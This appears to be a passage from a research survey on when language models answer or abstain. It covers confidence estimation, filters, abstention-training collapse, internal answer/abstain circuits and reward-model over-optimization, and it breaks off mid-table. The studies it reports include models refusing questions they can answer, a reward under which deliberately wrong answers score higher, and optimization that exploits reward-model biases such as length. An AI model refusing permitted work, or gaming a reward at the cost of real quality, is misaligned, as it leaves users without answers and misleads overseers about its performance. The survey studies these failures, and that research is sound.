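TruthRL also needs a good grader. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model grader with a simple rule, the trained model abstained on about 96% of the questions and got none right.

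### Four ways to estimate confidence in an answer

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a probability. The confidence estimate that takes the least computation is the geometric mean of these probabilities over the answer. For an answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the estimate is 0.6. The estimate can be low just because the model had several good ways to word the answer.

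The second method is self-assessment, in which the model judges its own answer "True" or "False". Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They also trained models to predict, before seeing any proposed answer, whether they could answer a question. These predictions were partly useful but poorly calibrated on new tasks.

Semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers disagree in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if each implied the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong in the same group, so the difference in wording adds no uncertainty. They then calculated the entropy of the groups. If eight answers mean one thing and two mean another, the entropy is 0.50.

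The grouping can go wrong. One model, asked when a television service launched, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method treated these as different answers, so the model looked uncertain. Semantic entropy also can't detect a mistake the model makes every time, such as a misconception it learned from its training data.

The fourth method uses a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer is correct. Training a probe requires answers that someone has already graded.

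We can compare these methods by AUROC, the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Farquhar and colleagues found an average of 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for self-assessment and 0.687 for a probe across 30 combinations of model and task.

Probes can do much better if they use the right activations. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used activations from the words that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital. For Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, this probe had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for a probe on the last token of the response and 0.75 for the best estimate from token probabilities.

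### Comparing the methods at matched coverage

A different group, Zhang and colleagues, compared abstention training with selective answering in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (October 2026). They use an example of two models to show why the usual scores are misleading:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 5% | 80% |
| Accuracy of those answers | 99% | 90% |
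| Correct answers, as a share of all questions | 4.95% | 72% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 0.05% | 8% |

The first model makes fewer errors and the second gives more correct answers, but this doesn't show which is better at choosing when to answer. The second model might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Zhang and colleagues therefore set each filter to let through the same share of answers as the abstention-trained model gave, then compared selective risk, the error rate on answered questions.

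At matched coverage, a method can have a lower error rate for only two reasons: it produces better answers, or it is better at withholding wrong ones. Let r₀ be the starting model's error rate on all questions and c the coverage. Then

selective risk = r₀/c − answering ability − ((1 − c)/c) × distinguishing ability

Answering ability is the number of wrong answers the method corrects minus the number of correct answers it makes wrong, all divided by the number of questions answered. Distinguishing ability is the share of questions left unanswered that the starting model got wrong.

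For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the published percentages correspond to these counts for every 1,000 questions:

| | Semantic entropy filter | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the starting model | 398 | 398 |
| Questions withheld | 273 | 273 |
| Starting errors among the withheld questions | 237 | 235 |
| Net number of errors corrected | 0 | 45 |
| Errors left among 727 answers | 161 | 118 |
| Selective risk | 22.1% | 16.2% |

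The two methods withheld almost the same number of wrong answers. TruthRL had a lower error rate because it answered more of the remaining questions correctly.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern across three models and three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined were ones the starting model had got wrong, compared with 84.6% for filtering by semantic entropy, 74.8% for self-assessment and 59.5% for answer probability. TruthRL and semantic entropy were within 1.4 points of each other in all nine combinations of model and question set. TruthRL was much better than the answer-probability filter at choosing which questions to decline, but no better than the semantic-entropy filter. Its remaining advantage was that it corrected more errors than it introduced, by a margin equal to 5.1% of the questions it answered.

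This matches Feng's results with image classifiers and suggests that a developer could get the better answers by training the model for accuracy as usual, then use a filter to decide when the model should abstain.

### Training for accuracy, then filtering

Zhang and colleagues tested this approach, which they called TAPS ("Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select"), against three methods that train models to abstain: R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, a newer method that adjusts the credit for abstaining during training. They trained the same starting models on the same questions, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, which raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points. They then filtered the answers with a probe before comparing the results.

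The table shows the average selective risk over the three models and three datasets. Each row uses the coverage of the abstention-trained method in its first column.

| Abstention-trained method | Its own risk | Starting model with a probe | Accuracy training, then a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.2% | 25.9% |
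| TruthRL, abstention reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward +0.5 | 28.1% | 31.5% | 26.0% |

TAPS's risk was 9.4 points lower than UCPO's, 8.1 lower than R-Tuning's and 1.5 lower than TruthRL's. Even a probe on the starting model did better than R-Tuning and UCPO on average.

TAPS's lead over TruthRL is less secure. TAPS had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, but its average lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before it answers. Its risk was 5.1 points lower on that model and 0.3 points higher on average on the other two. When TAPS used semantic entropy instead of a probe, its overall lead shrank to 0.2 points. These results show that filtering can match the best abstention training, but not that it is generally better.

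As a side effect, accuracy training often made the model's own confidence signals less informative, especially for Llama-3.1-8B. The probe held up better because Zhang and colleagues fitted a new one after training. A developer who updates a model may therefore need to refit its filter.

### Changing how often the model answers

With TruthRL, the closest equivalent to moving a filter's threshold is to retrain the model with a different reward for abstaining. If that reward is r, answering pays when the chance p of being right satisfies

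p − (1 − p) > r, or p > (1 + r)/2

Raising r from −0.5 to +0.5 should therefore raise the required chance of being correct from 25% to 75%, and the model should answer far fewer questions. But Zhang and colleagues found that in eight of nine cases, coverage varied by less than five percentage points across the three rewards, because training tends to drive answer rates into a narrow range. In the ninth case, coverage rose from 38.2% to 45.5%, although the higher reward should have lowered it.

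Wei and colleagues had more success on CRAG, where the same change in reward reduced coverage from 84.6% to 66.3%. Retraining can therefore control coverage in some settings, but each adjustment requires a new training run, and the resulting coverage is hard to predict.

A developer can also add a filter to a model trained to abstain. When Zhang and colleagues fitted a probe to the answers from TruthRL's version of Qwen3-8B, the combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage. But such a filter can only reduce coverage, because the model wrote no answers to the questions it declined.

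These comparisons also make filtering look a little easier than it is. To match coverage, Zhang and colleagues ranked all the test answers by confidence and kept the required number. An operator has to choose a confidence threshold before the questions arrive, so the filter may let through more or fewer answers than planned.

### A filter with its threshold fixed in advance

Terven and colleagues (October 2026) tested two filters with fixed thresholds on Qwen3-14B. The baseline was the calibrated self-assessment filter described earlier. The other was a learned selector, a second copy of the model with a small set of trainable weights. They trained the selector to predict whether an answer was correct, using four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions. The model that wrote the answers stayed the same. They calibrated both filters on 500 other TriviaQA questions and tested them at two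 values of τ. They also tested both on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, without recalibrating them.

| Dataset | τ | Baseline coverage | Baseline risk | Selector coverage | Selector risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.65 | 40.2% | 23.0% | 40.9% | 16.2% |
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.1% | 0% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| NQ-Open | 0.65 | 21.2% | 63.2% | 14.7% | 45.7% |
| NQ-Open | 0.85 | 0.2% | 100% | 4.3% | 33.8% |

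Across both thresholds combined, the selector raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate from 23.0% to 14.5%. Almost all of the added coverage came at τ = 0.85, where the baseline released only two of 2,000 answers. The results at τ = 0.65 are more informative, because the two filters released answers to nearly the same share of questions and the selector still released far fewer wrong ones.

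The selector did better because it learned from the content of the questions and answers. Terven and colleagues used the same 8,000 examples to refit the formula that converts the baseline's self-assessment scores into probabilities, but this brought no improvement.

On NQ-Open, the selector scored worse than a system that always abstains, which scores zero. To score above zero, a filter's error rate has to be below 35% at τ = 0.65 and below 15% at τ = 0.85. The selector's error rates were 45.7% and 33.8%. It still ranked answers better than the baseline (an AUROC of 0.787 against 0.648), but its probabilities were far too high. Only about 66% of the answers it scored as more than 85% likely to be correct were correct. Recalibrating it on graded NQ-Open answers might correct this, but would also lower coverage.

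Part of the loss may also come from the grading, which required an exact match with a listed answer. A review of 150 responses from both datasets found 40 correct answers that exact matching had marked wrong. Correcting these grades left the selector's advantage on TriviaQA almost unchanged. On NQ-Open, its average score rose from −0.012 to −0.004, which is too close to zero to distinguish from always abstaining.

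### Terven's reinforcement-learning runs

Terven and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B itself to answer or abstain. They ran four versions of the training three times each. The versions differed in how many responses they compared at once, whether each question appeared with one threshold or several, and whether the reward depended on the threshold. None of these changes had a clear effect, and the direction of the differences varied from run to run.

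One reinforcement-learning version happened to answer almost the same share of TriviaQA questions as the selector (31.0% against 30.9%), but its error rate was 25.7%, against the selector's 14.5%. However, the reinforcement-learning runs used 504 questions and the selector used 2,000, although the twelve reinforcement-learning runs took 23.7 hours in total and the three selector runs took 1.9. The exact-match grading may also have discouraged correct answers, since TruthRL failed badly with a rule-based grader. These runs are therefore weak evidence of what abstention training can achieve with more data and better grading.

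The results provide more evidence about how well a threshold controls coverage. Raising the threshold stated in the prompt from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the coverage of a version trained on several thresholds by only 2.0 points. The same change in threshold reduced the selector's coverage by 20 points.

### Filters on unfamiliar questions

A filter that learns from graded answers may fail when the questions change. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on ten datasets and tested each probe on the other datasets. The transferred probes rarely beat answer probabilities, except between tasks that required similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained error detectors on one language and tested them on another, using English and Arabic versions of the same questions. Performance fell for all six models, though by very different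 amounts.

Semantic entropy doesn't learn from graded examples, so it avoids this problem, but it requires ten extra answers to every question. Both semantic entropy and probes also have trouble detecting a wrong answer that the model gives consistently. Orgad and colleagues asked Mistral and Llama models each question 30 times and trained probes to predict the pattern of answers. The probes were good at predicting when a model would give many different answers (AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90), but much worse at predicting when it would keep repeating the same wrong one (0.59 to 0.67).

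Abstention training has transferred well in some tests and badly in others. R-Tuning produced models that refused 87% to 99% of questions with false premises or invented concepts, most of which the original models had answered. But in Wei's tests, a model trained with R-Tuning on CRAG declined to answer 91.3% of a set of math problems and solved only 2.4%, while the original model had solved 83.0%. A model trained with TruthRL solved 84.6% and answered 12.7% incorrectly, compared with 16.3% for the original model.

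None of these transfer tests compared abstention training with a filter at matched coverage. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested every method on the same dataset, so their results don't show which approach works better on unfamiliar questions.

### Larger models and longer answers

Zhang and colleagues used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and Terven and colleagues used one with 14 billion, all small by current standards. Wei and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model with TruthRL and reduced its average rate of wrong answers from 28.6% to 21.0%, but they did not compare it with a filter. Farquhar and colleagues found that self-assessment tended to improve with model size, so the best filter for a small model may not be the best for a large one.

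Both 2026 studies also used short factual questions that the models had to answer from memory. A longer answer can contain both true and false claims, and withholding all of it would lose the true ones. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims. For each claim, a language model generated questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each one several times. Disagreement among these answers was a better sign of a false claim than GPT-4's own judgment of whether the claim was true.

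## Why do language models trained to abstain answer too little or too much?

Language models tend to answer too much because developers usually test them in ways that reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one. Under this scoring, a guess can raise the score but never lower it, so leaving an answer blank has no advantage.

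Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and have a 10% chance of guessing right on each of the other 30. The one that abstains on those 30 scores 70 and makes no errors, but the one that guesses ranks higher because it scores 73 on average, with 27 errors.

More knowledge doesn't remove the problem, because some facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. Later training could teach it to abstain on such questions, but abstaining lowers its score on most tests.

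In a follow-up, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, examined ten widely used benchmarks and found only one that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. They also ran two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
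| o4-mini | None about scoring | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None about scoring | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the models aren't told to guess, o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it makes almost four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. When they are told to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so it had ranked lower because it was more cautious, not because it knew less.

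### How a penalty for errors can silence a model

A developer can discourage guessing by penalizing errors during training. A correct answer scores +1, an abstention 0 and an error −λ. This is the threshold rule on a different scale, and answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 82% for λ = 4.5.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, proved that this reward can train a model to refuse even questions it would almost certainly get right. Consider a model that gets easy questions right 90% of the time and hard ones 20% of the time. With λ = 4.5, the expected rewards for answering are

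easy question: 0.9 − 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45

hard question: 0.2 − 0.8 × 4.5 = −3.4

If half the questions are easy, the best policy is to answer only those, which scores 0.225 per question on average, whereas a model that answers everything averages −1.475.

Now suppose the model hasn't yet learned to treat the two kinds differently, so a single tendency controls how often it answers either. Let a be the probability that it answers, and let v = ln(a/(1 − a)) be the number that training adjusts. Developers usually also add a KL anchor, which is a penalty for departing from the original model. If the anchor has strength β and v started at v₀, the total push on v is

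a(1 − a) × (−1.475 − β × (v − v₀))

The factor a(1 − a) multiplies both the reward's push and the anchor's pull, and it approaches zero as the model stops answering. If the model starts by answering 88% of questions and β = 0.01, the two forces are:

| Share answered | Average reward | Push from the reward | Pull from the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | −1.30 | −0.156 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.74 | −0.369 | +0.0050 |
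| 1% | −0.015 | −0.015 | +0.0007 |
| 0.01% | −0.00015 | −0.00015 | +0.00001 |

The anchor is supposed to prevent this drift, but in this example it halts the drift only when the model answers about one question in 10⁶³. The training signal that could lead the model to answer the easy questions also fades, because it equals 0.45 × a(1 − a), which shrinks toward zero as a does. Meanwhile, the average reward rises toward zero, so a developer who watches only the average reward will think training is going well.

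The collapse happens only when three conditions hold at once: answering everything loses score on average, different questions share the internal signal that controls abstention, and abstaining is an action the model chooses during training. Che and colleagues show that if each question had its own control, the model would learn to answer the easy questions and decline the hard ones. With a shared signal of limited range, the model can still learn this eventually, but it may take an extremely long time.

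The researchers reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. They mixed easy and hard factual questions so that answering everything would lose points, and they limited the model's first token to two choices, answering or refusing. On 500 held-out questions that the model could usually answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% of these questions right. As a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000.

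In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also almost stopped answering within ten training steps. Its probability of answering stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps, then recovered.

### How the same penalty can disappear

A common way of processing rewards can produce the opposite error. Many training methods sample a group of responses to each question, subtract the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose 15 of 16 responses abstain and one answers. After this rescaling, the answer gets +3.87 if it is correct and −3.87 if it is wrong, whether λ is 1 or 100.

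The size of the penalty therefore has no effect once answers become rare. The model learns to answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds 50%, although the developer set the penalty for a threshold of 82%. Subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation preserves the penalty but doesn't prevent the collapse. Discarding groups in which every response earned the same reward doesn't prevent it either, because this only concentrates the same total signal into fewer training steps.

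Che and colleagues' theory is consistent with TruthRL's results, which showed fewer errors without collapse. TruthRL's penalty for wrong answers already implied a 50% confidence threshold for answering, and its retrieved documents may have made the models accurate enough that answering every question didn't lose points overall.

### Training a confidence report instead

Che and colleagues' repair takes abstention out of training. The model has to answer every question and also report a confidence c between 0 and 1. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

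2 × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

The squared term rewards accurate confidence. If an answer has a 20% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.16 for reporting 0.2 and 0.65 for reporting 0.9. On average, training pushes the reported confidence c in proportion to 2 × (true chance − c), which is zero only when c equals the true chance.

The 2 × Y term keeps a model from scoring higher by being wrong on purpose. Without it, an answer with a 40% chance of being right, reported with 40% confidence, scores 0.76 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer reported with 0% confidence scores 1. With the term, the scores are 1.56 and 1.

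After training, the developer withholds any answer whose reported confidence is below a threshold. This repair replaces built-in pessimism with an explicit uncertainty estimate. On the small model, coverage of the easier questions rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy.

These experiments show that the collapse can happen, but not how often it does in ordinary training. Che and colleagues chose the mix of questions to trigger it, used one family of models and didn't test refusals in the model's own words. They also used a trained probe to read the model's confidence from its internal activations, so their results don't show that a model can learn to state its confidence accurately in text.

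### One model for each penalty

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) used the same three-part reward to train separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B at six error penalties. The task was a set of logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth.

| Penalty λ | Wrong answers | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 15% | Almost none |
| 1 to 5 | Below 2% | 5–10% on easy puzzles, 60–95% on hard ones |
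| 10 | Below 1% | About 10% on easy puzzles, over 95% on hard ones |
| 20 | None | Everything |

The model with λ = 10 also nearly collapsed. It was declining 97% of the easy puzzles about 80 steps into training, but only 10% by step 300.

Che and colleagues' first condition fits this pattern. The model trained without a penalty got about 84% of the puzzles right and 16% wrong. If it answered everything, its average score would be about +0.04 at λ = 5, −0.76 at λ = 10 and −2.36 at λ = 20. The runs at λ = 10 and λ = 20, where this score is negative, are the two that stopped answering easy puzzles, one temporarily and one permanently. The match is only suggestive, because every model was less accurate early in training.

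Mohamadi and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3.5-4B on competition math problems. Raising λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstention from almost zero to 34%. Developers can therefore adjust a model's caution by retraining it, although the share of questions answered under TruthRL mostly stayed within a narrow range when its reward changed.

Training one model to handle every penalty worked less well than training separate models. Mohamadi and colleagues picked a random penalty for each training question and stated it in the prompt. This model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, versus 34 across the separate models. A model trained at the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better, which suggests that the changing penalty acted partly as noise during training.

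Separate models can work together, however, with the system passing a question to the next most cautious model whenever one abstains. On the logic puzzles, this arrangement answered 88.1% of questions correctly and needed an average of 2.2 models per question. But it loses much of the caution, since the last model almost never abstains, and 11.5% of the answers were wrong.

### Do models follow a stated scoring rule?

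Stating the penalty for an error in the prompt would be simpler than retraining. Kalai and colleagues recommend that benchmarks do this, for example by telling the model that abstaining earns 75% as much credit as a correct answer. A model that follows the rule should answer only if its chance of being right is above 75%.

In tests, the frontier models Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the confidence threshold for answering rose. When a correct answer scored +1 and an error −1, stating the scoring rule raised GPT-5's average from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. At the stricter thresholds of 75% and 90%, abstention increased too little, and all four models scored worse than a system that always abstains.

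Mohamadi and colleagues found that 11 frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, responded even less to stated penalties on math, medical and science questions. The penalties were 1, 5, 25 and 100 points per error, but the models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong averages 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 points per question, while one that always abstains scores 0. The difference between the two studies' results may come from the models or from the questions, since SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, and models may more easily recognize that they don't know these.

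In November 2026, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* separated a model's willingness to abstain from its obedience to the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Some prompts gave only the scoring rule, while others added a line telling the model to reply with an answer or "I abstain". The average abstention rates were:

| Stated threshold | Scoring rule only | With the added line |
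|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

The added line had a very large effect, while the threshold had almost none. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less as the rule became stricter. On 40% of the questions, one version declined to answer at one threshold but answered at a higher one.

Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain this. In another test, Moon showed the models one of their own answers and told them how likely it was to be correct. A model should release an answer that has a 70% chance of being correct when the threshold is 50% and withhold it when the threshold is 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04.

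Moon also trained OLMo 3 7B to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at the looser 30% threshold, which it hadn't seen in training. Training on four thresholds corrected the order, and the model answered 64% of questions at the 30% threshold, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But whether either trained model answered still depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words, both models answered about 93% of the questions at the 75% threshold, where they had previously declined nearly all of them.

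A filter outside the model, by contrast, always applies its threshold. With Moon's calibrated self-assessment filter, coverage fell from 46% to 17% to 4% as the threshold rose from 50% to 75% to 90%. But like Terven's selector, the filter could fail on new questions. When it was calibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, a different set of factual questions, its score at the 75% threshold was lower than the score for always abstaining.

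### What happens inside the model

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced what makes Claude 3.5 Haiku answer or decline a question. A "can't answer" pathway is active by default, and internal features that respond to familiar people or things switch it off. The model therefore answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when the name is invented. Artificially activating the recognition features for an invented person made the model answer that he played chess.

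This mechanism explains one kind of confident error, in which a name is familiar enough to switch off the default even though the model doesn't know the fact the user wants.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later account, covers ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and questions that have no answer or lack necessary information. Before writing anything, a model scores every possible first token. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that don't begin an abstention and subtracted the highest score among tokens that do. A positive difference favors answering, and the sign of the difference matched the model's behavior in 97.6% of cases.

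This difference tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about when to abstain. Even so, the difference was positive for 27% of those questions on average.

To find which parts of the model were responsible, Nguyen and colleagues gave each component a gate that could reduce the component's output. They trained the gates so that the model would favor answering answerable questions and abstaining on the others, while applying pressure to open or close every gate. The components whose gates resisted this pressure made up a median of 5.2% of each model.

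The components that promote abstention tend to act in later layers than those that promote answering, and they are often too weak to reverse the tendency to answer that has already built up. With the answer-promoting components amplified tenfold, the models almost never abstained wrongly, but even amplifying the abstention-promoting components a thousandfold didn't stop them from answering many unanswerable questions.

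The two accounts seem to disagree about the default, since Claude 3.5 Haiku abstains by default while the open models build up a tendency to answer. Both accounts may be right, because they concern different models and different reasons to abstain. A question about an unknown person contains an unfamiliar name, but a math problem with a missing number can look entirely familiar, so recognizing its contents wouldn't reveal that it has no answer.

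The components contain more information than the model uses. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to predict from each component's separate contribution whether a question was answerable. The network chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, 12.2 points more often than the models' own preference, and cut wrongful abstention from 32.0% to 12.7%. It also improved decisions by an average of 6.9 points on two datasets it hadn't seen in training. Its explicit estimate corrects both over-caution and overconfidence, but it detects only unanswerable questions, not false answers to ordinary ones.

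### How training examples set the default answer

In other networks, outputs on unfamiliar inputs drift toward a constant guess. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that as questions become less familiar, a language model's responses similarly move toward whatever its later training taught it to say about unfamiliar examples. The model learns to make up plausible answers if those examples came with specific answers it had no way of knowing, and tends to abstain if they came with "I don't know".

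Changing a small share of the training data can shift this default. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, changed 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples for four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They chose the examples with influence functions, which estimate how strongly each example affects a given behavior. Replacing the responses in those examples with abstentions made the models abstain more often on questions with no known answer, and replacing them with definite answers made the models abstain less.

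Making the same replacements in random examples had a smaller effect. Deleting the chosen examples or doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects, so the content of the responses mattered more than how much weight the examples had. A developer can therefore accidentally create over-caution or overconfidence through a few responses written for another purpose.

### The effect of reasoning training

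*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are worse than other models at noticing a missing fact, although the steps might be expected to help. The benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some that have false premises and some that leave out a necessary detail. One question is how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out.

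In a comparison of two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from, reasoning training reduced abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in math and science, the subjects the training focused on. Letting the models reason for longer made them more accurate on answerable questions but generally made abstention worse. The written reasoning sometimes included doubts or a statement that information was missing, but the model then made up the information and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often fail to abstain.

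Reasoning training probably encourages models to guess because it usually rewards only a correct final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this stage reduced abstention in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Reasoning itself doesn't seem to prevent abstention, since Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle models also reasoned before answering and learned to abstain once the reward made it worthwhile.

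In AbstentionBench, increasing model size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on abstention, but a carefully written system prompt increased it. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. The 2026 work on open models shows that the gap between internal signals and behavior has persisted, but doesn't measure whether newer reasoning training has the same effect.

### Error and abstention rates of frontier models

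Kalai and colleagues queried their four frontier models in February 2026. They also tested a filter that asks a model the same question twice, lets the model judge whether the two answers agree, and withholds the answer if they don't. Their published scores imply these rates on SimpleQA, without a stated scoring rule:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk | Abstained, with filter | Selective risk, with filter |
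|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% | 30% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% | 44% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% | 49% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% | 46% | 37% |

Newer models have since replaced all four, so these rates describe the frontier at the start of 2026, not the end. SimpleQA's questions are also deliberately difficult, so error rates on everyday questions are likely to be much lower.

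Claude Opus 4.5 abstained far more often than the other models, yet 45% of the answers it gave were wrong, nearly the same share as for GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro almost never abstained, and it had the lowest selective risk (the error rate on the questions a model answers) because it could answer more of the questions correctly.

The filter reduced the selective risk of all four models, but it also withheld some correct answers. Accuracy fell by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who added the filter would drop in a ranking based on accuracy. If the score instead added one point for each correct answer and subtracted one for each error, all four models would score higher with the filter.

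## Which kind of caution survives when training pushes against it?

Neither built-in pessimism nor explicit uncertainty estimates reliably keep a language model cautious when developers train it to score highly on a learned reward model. Disagreement among several reward models doesn't reveal the errors they share. A penalty for changing the language model works even when the reward models share errors, but it blocks good changes along with bad ones, and it can fail when harmful behavior was possible but rare before this training.

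A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, so that the larger the gap between two scores, the more likely people are to prefer the higher-scoring answer. A gap of 2, for example, means an 88% chance. They then train the language model to earn high scores, or have it write n answers and return the one with the highest score (best-of-n).

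Over-optimization happens when the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Yu, Wu and Block measured this in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. As the number of answers to choose from grew, accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On the harder BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

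The cause is a stronger form of the optimizer's curse. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that optimization concentrates on the answers that the reward model overrates, even if the model is accurate on average. If an uncertainty estimate is subtracted from the score, training also concentrates on answers whose uncertainty is underestimated.

### Ensembles of reward models

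Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They tried three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In this example, two of three reward models greatly overrate a bad answer:

| Answer | Three scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
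|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 5, 5, −1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Good | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The mean favors the bad answer, and both cautious rules favor the good one.

A much larger reward model judged the answers because asking people to judge every one would have cost too much. In some tests, Coste and colleagues also deliberately mislabeled 25% of the comparisons, because human raters often disagree. Neither cautious rule showed any over-optimization with up to 12,500 answers to choose from, but averaging the ensemble's scores did when the labels were noisy. With clean labels, the ensembles' final scores were up to about 30% higher than those of single reward models, and with noisy labels they were up to about 75% higher. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimization but didn't eliminate it.

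Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with comparisons made by people. They pretrained five language models from scratch and made five reward models from each, for every task and model size. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar comparisons. But on summaries and assistant replies, two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

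That diversity helped in best-of-n tests on summaries, where the largest ensembles with different pretraining beat the starting model's output 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models. The plain mean usually did about as well as the more cautious rules, so averaging out individual errors accounted for much of the benefit. The reward models in Coste's tests all shared their pretraining, so more varied ensembles might have done better there too.

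Even the diverse ensembles shared errors. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's replies contained lists, compared with roughly 8% in the human comparisons. Rewarding general quality doubled the length of summaries, while rewarding factual consistency made them shorter and left them without numbers.

### Errors that every reward model shares

Suppose three reward models all overrate long answers by 2 points and are otherwise perfect:

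| Answer | True quality | Each model's score | Disagreement | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
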